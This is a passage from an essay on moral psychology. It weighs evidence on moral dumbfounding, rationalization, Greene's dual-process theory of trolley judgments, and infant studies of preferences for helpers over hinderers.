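At the start, 20 percent of the 30 students said the act was OK. By the end, 32 percent did, which means that three or four people changed their minds. Many of the others ran out of arguments and said they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. The researchers used the term "moral dumbfounding" for keeping a moral judgment while admitting that one has no reason for it. Haidt told the philosopher Tamler Sommers (2005) in an interview that some of the students were flustered, while others were what Scott Murphy, who ran the experiment, called "comfortably dumbfounded" and said with complete composure that it was just wrong. Haidt concluded that knowing something is wrong and explaining why are completely separate processes.

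These interviews give only limited support for that conclusion. Some of the 68 percent who kept condemning the act may have thought their reasons were still good, in which case they were not dumbfounded. The interviewer had also decided in advance which reasons would count.

### Did anyone believe that the act was harmless?

An interviewer can tell a student that Julie and Mark came to no harm, but the student may not believe it. To check this, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, first asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable several parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. On average, the students gave 83 to the claim that the siblings would keep the secret, but 25 to the claim that the relationship would not suffer and 20 to the claim that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them.

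In their next study, Royzman and colleagues interviewed 28 students much as in the 2000 study, but let them choose from a list of reasons before and after the counterargument. Twenty-one condemned the act, and none changed their minds. The average number of reasons they chose fell from about two to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. By the usual signs, most of them were dumbfounded, but when the interviewer then asked whether they could believe that the act would have no bad consequences, all 21 said no.

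Royzman and colleagues pointed out this inconsistency to 17 of the students, who all agreed that they shouldn't have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if no harm could occur. That is a natural way to understand an interviewer who keeps repeating that there was no harm. But these explanations are hard to use as evidence against Haidt, who thinks people are bad at explaining their own behavior after the fact. The students' disbelief in the harmless ending is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on their knowing why they answered as they did.

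The last study tried to count the people who really had no reason for their judgment. In three surveys over a semester, 53 undergraduates judged the story, said whether they believed its harmless ending, and said whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even when nobody gets hurt. Only 14 both believed the act was harmless and thought harmless acts are acceptable. Ten of the 14 had said that what Julie and Mark did was OK, as a rationalist would predict of people with no reason to condemn it. The researchers interviewed the other four. One changed her verdict, one changed her principle, and one said he had only meant to report what most people think. The fourth saw the inconsistency and would not or could not resolve it. Royzman and colleagues therefore put the rate of dumbfounding at one in 53, or about 2 percent.

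Royzman and colleagues also compared doubt about the relationship with physical disgust as predictors of condemnation. Each predicted it on its own, but only doubt about the relationship did when both were in the same analysis. This counts against Haidt's view that a flash of revulsion produces the verdict, but it doesn't settle whether the doubt or the condemnation came first. People who already condemn an act tend to infer that it does harm, and the researchers accept that some of their students may have done so. They reply that these students still sincerely believed in the harm, and so had a reason. That is a good answer to the charge that people condemn the act without any reason, but it doesn't answer Haidt's main claim, because a sincere belief formed to support a verdict is what he means by a post hoc reason.

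Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, suggested that people can accept that an act caused no harm and still have a reason to condemn it. A drunk driver who hits nobody has done wrong because he might have killed someone, and Julie and Mark also took a risk. Among 238 Americans who read a milder version about first cousins, ratings of how likely the act was to cause harm correlated at 0.64 with ratings of how wrong it was. But when Stanley and colleagues also asked a second group about disgust, disgust correlated with wrongness more closely than risk did, at 0.80 against 0.61. A further experiment supports their explanation more directly, because drawing people's attention to the harm that might have happened made their judgments harsher.

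Whether an act seems harmless also depends on who is judging. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues, 2022) describes interviews in which Brahmins in India condemned a son for eating chicken shortly after his father's death. The Brahmins believed this would do the father very serious harm by keeping his soul from reaching the afterlife, whereas an American psychologist might see it as a harmless breach of custom.

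### Counting the dumbfounded again

McHugh, McGann and colleagues objected in *Reasons or Rationalisations* that agreeing with a reason doesn't show that it produced the judgment. Suppose Pat doesn't want to go swimming because it is too much effort. His friend adds that there is a surfing competition on and the place will be packed, and Pat says "exactly". He now endorses a reason that played no part in his decision, but Royzman's surveys would have counted it as his reason.

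McHugh and colleagues ran three online studies, with 110, 111 and 502 people. Participants read about Julie and Mark, explained their judgment in their own words, and saw a series of counterarguments. They then had to choose one of three statements: that there was nothing wrong with the act, that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. The researchers counted people who chose the last statement as dumbfounded. Between 18 and 19 percent of participants chose it in each study.

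When the researchers removed everyone who had endorsed either of Royzman's two reasons, dumbfounding almost disappeared in the smaller studies. Of the people who remained, none of the 14 in the first study were dumbfounded, two of the 20 in the second were, and nine of the 84 in the third were. But this rule also removed between 53 and 56 percent of the people who had said there was nothing wrong with the act. These people had endorsed a supposed reason for condemning Julie and Mark without condemning them, so McHugh and colleagues concluded that the rule wrongly excluded people. They replaced it with a stricter rule, which excluded people only if they had also mentioned the reason in their own words. Under this rule, 15 percent of the remaining people were dumbfounded in each of the first two studies and 18 percent in the third.

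The objection about Pat is right, but the figure of more than half is weaker evidence than it seems. Someone can believe that the act might damage the relationship and still think it permissible, just as people accept that divorce hurts children without thinking that every divorce is wrong. Other considerations outweigh the harm for that person, but the same harm may be the decisive reason for someone who condemns the act.

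McHugh and colleagues also tested whether people apply a principle about harm consistently, by asking whether boxing and contact sports such as rugby are wrong. Only one of the 111 people in the second study condemned all risky activities and also stated and endorsed the harm principle in the case of Julie and Mark. With this requirement added, 14 percent of the eligible people in the second study and 20 percent in the third were dumbfounded. But to meet the requirement, people had to hold that all risky activities are wrong, which hardly anyone believes. A person can tolerate rugby and still object to incest because of what it might do to a family.

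A further problem with the measure is that people can evidently choose the option of not being able to think of a reason even when they have one. In the largest study, the stricter rule excluded 208 people because they had both stated and endorsed a principle, and 36 of them had chosen that option. Some may have stated very little, since the researchers counted "it's just wrong" as a principle. The question that introduced the options also asserted that Julie and Mark had harmed no one, and asked how there could then be anything wrong. The same kind of assertion had made Royzman's students drop reasons they still believed.

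Until then, nearly all the evidence had come from Western participants. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used the same three options in China, in India and with a third group mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. They added other stories, including one about a lab assistant who eats flesh from a body due for disposal. In the trolley story, someone kills a man by pushing him off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. For the third group, they replaced the incest and cannibalism stories with less offensive ones, about a man who breaks a promise to his dying mother and a family that eats its dog after a car kills it. The table shows the percentage of each group who said the act was wrong but couldn't think of a reason.

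| Story | China (42 people) | India (181) | Middle East and North Africa, mainly (253) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz steals the drug | 19 | 11 | 12 |
| Trolley | 21 | 26 | 19 |
| Incest | 17 | 18 | not used |
| Cannibalism | 31 | 24 | not used |
| Broken promise | not used | not used | 9 |
| Eating the dog | not used | not used | 16 |

Another 123 Chinese students read only the cannibalism story, and 38 percent of them were dumbfounded. In each group that read four stories, 39 to 50 percent were dumbfounded at least once. All the groups came largely from universities, so they don't represent their countries. But dumbfounding is not limited to American students or to stories about incest.

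The trolley results are the most revealing, and they don't favor Haidt. The obvious reason why it might be wrong to push a man off a bridge is that it kills him. When a quarter of the Indian participants said it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, they probably meant that they couldn't answer the argument about saving five lives. People often lose an argument even though they had a reason for their view.

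McHugh and colleagues explain dumbfounding in a way that lies between the two accounts. They think people learn to classify acts as wrong much as they learn other categories, by practicing until it becomes automatic. Sometimes the practice includes discussing reasons, but with taboos it rarely does, because people avoid the subject. In 2016, for example, a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalize incest between consenting adults. People who have only seen a subject dismissed like this would have a firm judgment but very little practice defending it.

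### Rationalization without taboos

The dispute over Julie and Mark depends on what people privately believed, which is hard to establish. Other experiments avoid this problem because the researchers control the cause of a choice and can compare it with the explanation people give. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected many examples in 1977. In one that Haidt describes, people took electric shocks of increasing strength. Some had first swallowed a dummy pill that supposedly caused palpitations and butterflies in the stomach, which are also symptoms of being shocked. They tolerated four times as much shock as the others, apparently because they blamed the pill for what they felt. Only a quarter of them said they had made this connection. The rest gave other explanations, and one suggested that he had got used to shocks by building radios as a boy.

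Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behavior by working out what would plausibly make someone behave that way, much as an observer would, rather than by remembering its causes. The experiment supports this for the group, but not for every member of it, because some people can stand strong shocks without a pill. The man with the radios may have been one of them.

Haidt and Thalia Wheatley applied the same logic to moral judgment. They hypnotized people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read one word, either "take" or "often", and then gave them stories about mildly disgusting acts. People condemned the acts more harshly when the story contained their word. No one could defend the word's presence as a reason for harsher condemnation, so the feeling must have affected the judgment directly. However, the stories were already somewhat disgusting, and the result shows that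 a feeling can make a verdict more severe, not that it usually produces the verdict.

The clearest demonstration that people can produce moral reasons after the fact is a survey that secretly reversed some of the statements people had rated. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements. Some people rated general principles, and others rated current issues such as government surveillance of email. When they turned the page, glue on the back of the clipboard pulled off a slip of paper and exposed new wording underneath. The new wording reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged. A person who had agreed that the government should not be allowed to monitor email now appeared to have agreed that it should be.

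The researchers then asked people to read some of the statements aloud and explain their answers. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and 53 percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original answer on at least one statement. These arguments can't have produced the original answers, because they supported the other side. The Julie and Mark interviews could not rule out that people's reasons had produced their judgments.

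The survey shows that a fluent, sincere explanation is poor evidence of how someone reached a judgment, as Rest and Haidt had both argued. It doesn't show that people usually invent their reasons. Many issues have good arguments on both sides, and someone who mildly opposes surveillance has probably heard the case for it. If she thinks she favored it, she can sincerely repeat that case, even if she had weighed both sides carefully before giving her first answer. Nearly a third of the participants also caught both reversals.

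It is also unsafe to infer that people who can't state a reason weren't responding to one. Most English speakers know that "a red big bus" sounds wrong, though few can state the rule about adjective order that they are following. Similarly, a student who can't say why Julie and Mark did wrong may be responding to the danger that such an act poses to a family. McHugh and colleagues observe that Haidt doesn't clearly distinguish judgments caused by reasons from judgments caused by reasoning. If the danger affected the student's verdict without her noticing, a reason caused her judgment but she did no reasoning, at least as Haidt and Kohlberg define it. Her judgment would be an intuition that depends on facts about the case, and it should weaken if she became convinced that there was no danger. The interviewers in the 2000 study never found out whether it would. They told the students that nobody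 had been harmed, but if those students were like Royzman's, most of them didn't believe it.

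## Can reasoning change a moral judgment?

People who explain their judgments badly may still have reached some of them by reasoning. Haidt allows for this but thinks people rarely do it on their own. His critics mostly accept that quick intuitions are common, but argue that he underestimates how much a person's own thinking shapes or corrects them.

### Preparing an intuition in advance

Pizarro and Bloom (2003), in *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions*, argued that people can use reasoning to affect an intuition long before it occurs. One way is to change how they think about a situation. A phone number in a spouse's pocket makes one person jealous and another curious, depending on what each takes it to mean. In an experiment they describe, people watched films of factory accidents. Those asked to take a detached, analytical attitude showed less physical distress than those told only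 what the films were about.

People can also choose what they react to, much as a dieter stays out of the ice cream aisle. Students who chose a course on racism with an African American professor had less negative automatic reactions to African Americans afterwards. But people can use this control to avoid feeling sympathy. In another study, participants who knew they would be asked to help someone preferred to watch an unemotional film about that person.

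The course on racism is a less clear case of reasoning than it seems, because laboratory exposure to admired African Americans had a similar effect. Exposure can therefore change the reaction without any reasoning, and reasoning matters only if it led the students to sign up. Lacewing writes in *Expert moral intuition and its development* that Haidt is happy to recommend such indirect methods but takes the need for them as a sign that reasoning is weak. A student who could argue herself out of a prejudice wouldn't need the course. The psychologist Darcia Narvaez, one of Haidt's main critics, counts the same methods as evidence of reason's influence. Their disagreement is over how much credit reasoning should get, since they agree about what happens. If a student takes the course because she has concluded that her reactions are unfair, it seems right to say that her reasoning changed her later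 judgments, though slowly and with no guarantee of success.

Haidt also replies that such reasoning is rare. Pizarro and Bloom accept that it may be rare but argue that it can still be important. Someone who once thinks hard about stem cell research may respond to the issue automatically from then on. Psychologists who counted her judgments over a year would find that nearly all were intuitive, including those that began as a reasoned conclusion. Pizarro and Bloom also point out that people face many questions that gut reactions don't answer, such as how much to give to charity or how to balance work and family.

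### Correcting a first reaction

In *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, Fine (2006) argued that people can also stop a first reaction from becoming a judgment. Most of her evidence comes from research on stereotypes, which Haidt had used as an example of automatic moral judgment. In the study he cited, Patricia Devine flashed words at people too briefly for them to notice. People who saw mostly words linked to the negative stereotype of Black Americans then rated a character in a story as more hostile.

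Later experiments showed that people can resist this kind of influence. In one, researchers brought positive or negative personality traits to people's minds, then asked for their impression of someone. Most people's impressions shifted toward the traits. People who were trying to be accurate resisted the shift, unless they also had to keep rehearsing a string of digits. Because automatic processes don't need attention, Fine concludes that these people were using deliberate thinking to correct their impressions.

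Fine also thinks that such corrections can become automatic with practice. In a study by Margo Monteith and Corrine Voils, people low in prejudice rated racist jokes. Those who had admitted that they sometimes reacted to minorities in ways they thought they shouldn't liked the jokes more when distracted. People who had reported no such reactions disliked the jokes equally whether distracted or not. Fine suggests that this second group had trained themselves out of the unwanted reaction. But the researchers compared two groups at one time and didn't follow anyone through a change, so some of these people may never have had the reaction.

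Few of these studies asked anyone whether an act was wrong, and people sometimes corrected themselves for non-moral reasons. In one study, participants judged an elderly woman, Hilda, less stereotypically if they expected to work with her for a cash prize. In the 2010s, other laboratories failed to replicate several well-known results from this kind of priming research, so no single experiment here is strong evidence.

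Haidt could also reply that a person who suppresses a stereotype does so because she thinks stereotyping is wrong, a view she may have absorbed from her friends without reasoning about it. In that case one intuition is correcting another, and her deliberate effort only carries out the correction. Some philosophers object that a creature unable to step back from its reactions and endorse or reject them wouldn't be making moral judgments at all. They may be right about what counts as a moral judgment, but their argument doesn't establish how often people step back.

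### Following a principle without stating it

Haidt's critics can also argue that a judgment may follow a principle even if the person can't state it. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested this by first establishing which principles people's judgments followed and then asking them to explain the pattern. They looked at three:

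- The action principle: causing harm by acting is worse than causing the same harm by failing to act.
- The intention principle: harming someone as a means to a goal is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect.
- The contact principle: causing harm by touching the victim is worse than causing it without touching them.

The researchers wrote pairs of stories that differed in only one of these respects. In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar, because the man's body will slow it and save five people. In the paired story, which tests the intention principle, Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track, and the lever also happens to drop a man in front of it there. Online, 332 people rated how permissible each act was on a seven-point scale. In 17 of the 18 pairs, the average ratings differed reliably in the direction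 the principle predicted.

Participants then saw some of their own pairs of judgments side by side and explained the difference. For the action principle, 81 percent of explanations mentioned a difference between the stories that could account for the judgments, compared with 60 percent for the contact principle and only 32 percent for the intention principle. When explaining judgments that involved the intention principle, people often said they couldn't explain their ratings, denied that there was any moral difference, or claimed to have pressed the wrong button. Some invented facts, for example by assuming that a harm described in the story wouldn't happen.

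Cushman and colleagues concluded that the action principle fits the conscious-reasoning account and the intention principle fits the intuitionist one. The second conclusion is safer, because people who can't state a principle even with both stories in front of them probably didn't apply it consciously a few minutes earlier, whereas people who can state one may have worked it out only when asked. In the contact cases, people could usually identify physical contact as the difference but were relatively unwilling to accept that it mattered morally. Putting the principle into words gives someone in that position a reason to revise her judgment that she didn't have before.

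Formal education doesn't seem to produce the intention pattern. Hauser et al. (2007), in *A dissociation between moral judgments and justifications*, found it in a large online sample, with little variation by age, education or religion. Cushman and Greene (2011) note that some patterns of this kind are established by early childhood. The principles may not be specifically moral. Cushman and Young (2011) showed that the distinctions between acting and failing to act, and between means and side effects, also affect how people think about events outside morality. They found evidence that these nonmoral ways of thinking explain why the distinctions affect moral judgment. For example, a man who pulls a lever may seem more like the cause of a death than a man who leaves the lever alone. So people's intuitions are orderly and depend on features of the case, as rationalists would hope, but that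 order need not come from reasoning.

### Can rationalization be useful?

Even if people often work out their principles after judging, doing so could improve their later judgments. Cushman argued in 2020 that rationalization has this function. Habits, instincts and social norms contain useful information that people can't consult directly. By asking what beliefs and desires would have made their behavior sensible, people can put some of that information into words and use it in later reasoning.

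Suppose a nurse always checks on the quietest patient first, a habit she picked up from older colleagues. A student asks her why, and she says that the sickest patients are often too weak to complain. She had never thought of this before, so it can't have been her reason. But the explanation may well be true, and she can now teach it to the student or act on it in a ward where her habit doesn't apply.

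One objection is that a rationalization can be no better than the habit behind it. If the nurse has always left patients who speak little English until last, she may explain that they seem content and would ask if they needed something. She has then turned a bad habit into a false belief, which she may defend more stubbornly than the habit itself. Cushman can accept such cases because he claims only that rationalization is useful in general, but whether it is depends on how good people's habits are. His argument does weaken one inference that readers often draw from Haidt, because a reason that came after one judgment may still help cause the next.

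### Greene's dual-process theory

The psychologist Joshua Greene argues that reasoning regularly plays a part in moral judgment. He starts from how differently people judge two cases. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people approve of diverting it. In the footbridge case, the trolley story McHugh and colleagues used, most people think it is wrong to push the man, although pushing him would also kill one person and save five.

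Philosophers call a verdict utilitarian if it favors the best overall outcome, and deontological if it follows a duty or right, such as the duty not to kill, even when the outcome is worse. In Greene's dual-process theory, as Patil et al. (2021) summarize it, an automatic, emotional system favors deontological decisions and a deliberative system supports utilitarian ones. On this theory, the thought of pushing a man to his death sets off a strong aversion that the thought of turning a switch doesn't, so people are free to count lives in the switch case. The theory holds that those who approve of pushing have reasoned about harms and benefits and overridden their aversion.

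The ratings Cushman and colleagues collected fit the first half of this theory fairly well. People rated pushing the man by hand about 1.6 points less permissible than Dennis's act, which resembles the switch case. About two-thirds of that gap came from using hands instead of a lever. Someone calmly applying a principle would seem to have little reason to give that difference so much weight.

In 2004, Greene and colleagues looked for evidence of deliberation by scanning people's brains while they considered moral dilemmas. In one, enemy soldiers will find and kill a group of townspeople unless a mother smothers her crying baby. Such difficult cases produced more activity than easy ones in a region associated with abstract reasoning, and the activity was greater when people chose the utilitarian option, which in this case is to smother the baby. Fine considers whether this activity could be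 post-hoc rationalization, since a scanner can't separate events that happen close together. She thinks it unlikely, because nobody had asked the participants to justify themselves and because rationalization wouldn't explain the extra activity for utilitarian choices. But it might explain that activity, since a person who has just decided to smother a baby may have more to justify to herself than one who has refused.

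Greene's theory resembles Kohlberg's only in part. Kohlberg put principles in Kant's tradition at the top of moral development, while Greene traces many typically Kantian verdicts to emotion. The philosopher Guy Kahane finds this link between a type of mental process and a type of verdict the most striking feature of the research. There is no obvious reason why the link should hold in general. For example, Kant thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding, and hardly anyone would reach that verdict by instinct.

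Several findings now suggest that reasoning and moral judgment are only loosely linked. In 2012 Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Greene reported that people gave more utilitarian answers after solving puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, which was meant to make them more reflective. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the work, one from a 2018 project on experimental philosophy and one from a 2023 collection of student replications. Both failed, and in the later one the puzzles did not make people more utilitarian.

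Part of the trouble may be that a standard dilemma offers only two answers. A woman who cares about both the five people and the man on the bridge has to choose one, and researchers then record her as lacking the other concern. Byrd and Conway, in *Not all who ponder count costs*, criticized earlier work for treating the two concerns as opposites. They found that people who did well on arithmetic puzzles had stronger utilitarian tendencies, but people who did well on logical puzzles had stronger tendencies of both kinds. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, describes research in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences, nearly the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts.

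Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested Greene's claim about timing. They asked people to answer immediately, under time pressure and while remembering something else, and then to answer again after time to think. Many people gave the cost-benefit answer at once. These people can't have needed slow deliberation to overcome a contrary reaction, and a preference for saving five people over one may itself be an intuition. This result counts against Greene's theory and gives some support to Haidt's. But neither this result nor the failed replications show that deliberation has no effect. If thinking about reasons makes people more sensitive to norms, it changes their judgments, though not in the direction Greene expected.

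### When does reasoning move a verdict?

Paxton, Ungar and Greene's other experiment is more relevant to Haidt's account. They gave people the story of Julie and Mark, followed by either a weak or a strong argument that the act was acceptable. The weak argument was that the act added to the love in the world. The strong one was that people feel disgust at incest because it used to produce unhealthy children, which contraception now prevents. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only if they had to think for a while before answering.

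If people had responded only to the fact that someone disagreed with them, both arguments should have worked equally well. The need for time also suggests that people were thinking the argument through. Haidt could reply that a good argument works by prompting a new intuition, which sometimes takes a minute or two. But if that intuition depends on whether the argument is good, the process is hard to distinguish from reasoning. The puzzle experiment in the same paper failed, which is a reason for caution, though it doesn't bear directly on this result.

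Drawing attention to a neglected consideration can also change a judgment. In the experiment on possible harms by Stanley and colleagues, people who read about what could have gone wrong for the cousins rated the act 5.04 for wrongness on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.57 for those who read about harmless alternatives, such as a trip to Switzerland. The difference is small, and the added reasons supported condemnation, which was already the more common reaction. People find it much harder to take reasons against their own view seriously. Stanley and colleagues describe an earlier study in which participants who made decisions about moral dilemmas and then evaluated reasons on the other side rarely changed their minds and often became more confident. In other research they cite, reminding people of a moral principle they already accepted led many to revise a judgment, perhaps because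 such a principle is easier to take seriously than an opponent's argument.

The way a choice is presented also affects moral judgment. Bartels (2008) found that when people evaluated two options together, their approval depended on the total harm, not on whether someone caused or merely allowed it. When they evaluated each decision separately, their approval depended partly on whether they endorsed moral rules. Comparing the options seems to make the numbers harder to ignore, although noticing that five is more than one takes little reasoning.

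People also judge more carefully when they expect to answer for their judgments. In an experiment that Fine describes, participants watched a film of a teenager being brutally beaten and then judged defendants in unrelated negligence cases. Their anger made them harsher and less attentive to mitigating circumstances. Participants who expected to explain their judgments to a researcher did not show this effect. They reached fairer verdicts, whereas Haidt's lawyer comparison would lead us to expect the same harsh verdicts with better defenses.

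In all these experiments, researchers supplied something that people often lack in everyday life, such as a good argument or a quiet moment to consider it. Haidt describes his position on his *Moral Psychology* page as "intuitive primacy (but not dictatorship)", and he can accept all these results while holding that such conditions are unusual. In *Moral Psychology Must Not Be Based on Faith and Hope* (2010), he replied to Narvaez that the partnership between reasoning and intuition is far from equal. But according to Lacewing, he has also admitted that existing evidence can't establish their precise roles, partly because so many experiments use contrived situations. Haidt and Narvaez both think it would help to have people keep diaries of their moral judgments, which could show how often people reconsider them unprompted.

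## Where do a child's moral intuitions come from?

Haidt believes that people seldom reconsider their intuitions unprompted. If he is right, moral development must mostly consist of changes in those intuitions. Kohlberg's stages can't describe these changes, because they classify the reasons people give. An intuitionist therefore needs a separate account of how a child comes to feel that some acts are wrong, and Haidt sketched one in 2001.

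### Inborn intuitions and the culture that selects them

Haidt thinks evolution has prepared children to develop many moral intuitions, such as sympathy and loyalty. These emerge as children mature, and their culture then shapes them. Psychologists have usually asked instead how children acquire morality from outside. Haidt points to chimpanzees, which enforce norms about mating and touching infants, and repay both favors and slights. They do this without language, so they can't be relying on arguments. But a chimpanzee usually retaliates only for harm to itself, whereas humans also punish people who have wronged someone else.

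Haidt's main evidence from children comes from the anthropologist Alan Fiske. Fiske argued that children develop ways of relating to others in a fixed order: sharing with those close to them in infancy, deference to rank by age three, equal treatment at around four, and exchange by price or proportion later in childhood. Western parents urge children to share from early on, so if children learned fairness from their parents, they should become fairer gradually. According to Fiske, children care little about fairness until about four and then demand it everywhere, even where nobody has encouraged it. A four-year-old might insist that her baby brother get exactly as many grapes as she does, even though he can't chew them. Haidt thinks such a sudden change looks more like an ability maturing than a child learning a norm.

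The age at which a sense of fairness appears is less clear than it seemed in 2001. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) cite studies in which infants as young as four months seemed to expect strangers to treat each other fairly. If those studies are right, the change at age four may be that children become willing to insist on fairness, which parents could have encouraged.

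Haidt compares the way culture shapes moral intuitions to the way children learn the sounds of a language. Babies can tell apart hundreds of speech sounds, but within a few years they lose some distinctions that their language doesn't use. The anthropologist Richard Shweder sorted moral concerns into three groups: autonomy, which covers rights and welfare; community, which covers duty and loyalty; and divinity, which covers piety and purity. Haidt thinks every child is ready to develop intuitions of all three kinds, but most cultures emphasize only one or two, and the others weaken.

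Children absorb their culture's moral emphasis mainly by taking part in its customs. In Orissa, in eastern India, worshippers must bathe before they enter the central courtyard of a temple, and only the Brahmin priest may enter the room where the deity sits. Homes have purer and less pure rooms, and people regard the head as pure and the feet as polluting. A child there learns when to take off her shoes and how to touch her head to the feet of someone she respects. When adults later talk to her about sacredness, the idea already feels obviously true. An American visitor who learns the same rules will know them only as facts.

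In this account, explicit instruction contributes little to a child's moral intuitions. Fiske reviewed evidence that adults in most cultures teach children surprisingly little, and that children learn mostly by watching and imitating. He thought anthropologists had overlooked this because they relied on what people told them. Someone who learned a custom by imitation has to invent an explanation when an anthropologist asks for one, much as the people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments did when asked to explain their behavior.

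Haidt also thinks children learn their values more from other children than from their parents, just as immigrants' children pick up their classmates' accents. He cites a 1992 study by Yasuko Minoura of Japanese children who spent a few years in California. Those who lived there between the ages of 9 and 15 came to feel about friendship the way Americans do. Younger children learned the American norms only superficially, with no lasting effect, and older ones could state the norms but didn't feel them. Haidt takes this as evidence for a sensitive period in late childhood and adolescence. But friendship norms are only partly moral, and the older children may just have had fewer close American friends.

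If people's intuitions settle by the end of adolescence, adults of different ages should have similar moral concerns. Haidt proposed five innate systems behind these concerns. Bownds (2007), in *Moral Universals*, describes two as protecting individuals, through concerns about harm and fairness, and three as strengthening groups, through loyalty, respect for authority, and purity. Castilla-Estévez and Blázquez-Rincón (2021), in *Age and Moral Foundations*, combined 239 samples from 122 studies that measured how much people care about these concerns. The average correlations with age ranged from −0.02 to 0.08. Even the largest means that age accounts for less than 1 percent of the differences between people.

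Haidt would expect this result, but Kohlberg could expect it too, because his stages concern only moral reasoning. A woman may care about fairness as much at 60 as she did at 20 but reason about it quite differently. Castilla-Estévez and Blázquez-Rincón also acknowledge that a correlation can miss a concern that rises in middle age and falls later.

### Do babies prefer helpers?

The best-known evidence for inborn moral intuitions comes from *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007). Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom staged a puppet show for babies in which a wooden shape with large eyes tried and failed to climb a hill. In some scenes a "helper" shape pushed the climber up from below, and in others a "hinderer" pushed it back down. An experimenter then held out the helper and the hinderer for the baby to choose between. Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds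 reached for the helper. Babies also preferred a helper to a neutral shape, and a neutral shape to a hinderer. The researchers concluded that the ability to evaluate others is probably a biological adaptation and may be a foundation for moral thought. In *Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers* (2013), Hamlin went further and argued for an innate "moral core" that stays much the same throughout life and limits how experience can shape a person's morality.

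Other laboratories got mixed results, so a consortium called ManyBabies, which included Hamlin, repeated the hill experiment on a much larger scale. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 babies, and the analysis included 567 of them, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. The helper was chosen by 49.3 percent. In a control condition, in which the shape on the hill was a lifeless object, 55.9 percent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from the 50 percent expected by chance.

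This is strong evidence against the original result, in which 26 of 28 babies chose the helper. But the hill is only one of the scenarios researchers have used. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* (Margoni and Tan, 2026) combined results from 4,036 children under three, including studies in which characters comforted someone or shared things fairly. Overall, 64 percent preferred the character who behaved well. This could happen if 28 percent of babies reliably preferred such characters and the rest chose at random. Studies with more babies found smaller effects, which suggests that 64 percent may still be too high, although Margoni and Tan found no sign that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. Results also differed between live shows and films, which may explain part of the gap between the 2007 study, which used a live show, and the ManyBabies study, which used films.

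Even a real preference at six months could come from experience, so Geraci and colleagues tested five-day-old babies. On one side of a screen, a gray ball seemed to try to climb a slope, and a second ball pushed it to the top. On the other side, the second ball pushed it to the bottom. The newborns looked at the helping for an average of 45.6 seconds and at the hindering for 30.1, and 14 of the 18 looked longer at the helping. When the ball on the slope was inert, only 6 of 18 looked longer at the upward push. In a preregistered repeat of the helping and hindering videos, 14 of 18 newborns again looked longer at the helping. The researchers had also planned to repeat the inert-ball version but couldn't, because Geraci moved to another university and lost access to newborns.

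Five-day-olds can't have learned much about helping, so these results are better evidence of something inborn than results from older babies. But the samples are tiny, and babies may look longer at something without approving of it. Geraci and colleagues accept that young babies may simply be drawn to characters who go along with what another character is doing, and that it is still unclear whether babies' first responses are moral at all.

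Babies' social preferences don't seem to extend to people who behave inconsistently. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) showed 11-month-olds puppets that either returned a lost ball or took it away. The babies looked more at a puppet that always helped than at one that always hindered. When the puppets acted out of character one time in five, the babies no longer reliably preferred the more helpful one. Siblings, who both take and return a baby's toys, are probably less consistent than these puppets.

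The infant studies are better evidence on whether morality is inborn than on whether intuition or reasoning drives it. If babies turned out not to prefer helpers, Haidt could still say that the relevant intuitions mature later, as he says of fairness. If babies do prefer helpers, a rationalist such as Turiel could say that the preference only draws children's attention to harm, and that by age four they have worked out from what they see that hitting is wrong.

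### Is there a moral grammar?

Some researchers take the comparison between morality and language more literally than Haidt does. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008), in *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy*, argued that all humans have a moral faculty that produces judgments from the causes and consequences of actions. They modeled it on the linguist Noam Chomsky's theory that children are born with unconscious knowledge of the general form of grammar. The legal scholar John Mikhail has developed the idea in the most detail. He thinks that when people hear about a death on a railway track, they unconsciously work out who did what, what it caused, and whether the death was the agent's means or a side effect. They then apply unconscious rules to this analysis to reach a verdict. Feelings may follow the verdict, whereas in Haidt's account they are part of the intuition.

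The case for a moral grammar rests mainly on an argument linguists call the poverty of the stimulus. Most people judge it worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect, but Cushman and colleagues found that they often can't explain why. Parents who can't state such a principle can't explicitly teach it, yet children seem to acquire these distinctions early and without much help. Defenders of moral grammar conclude that the principles, or the means of building them, must be inborn.

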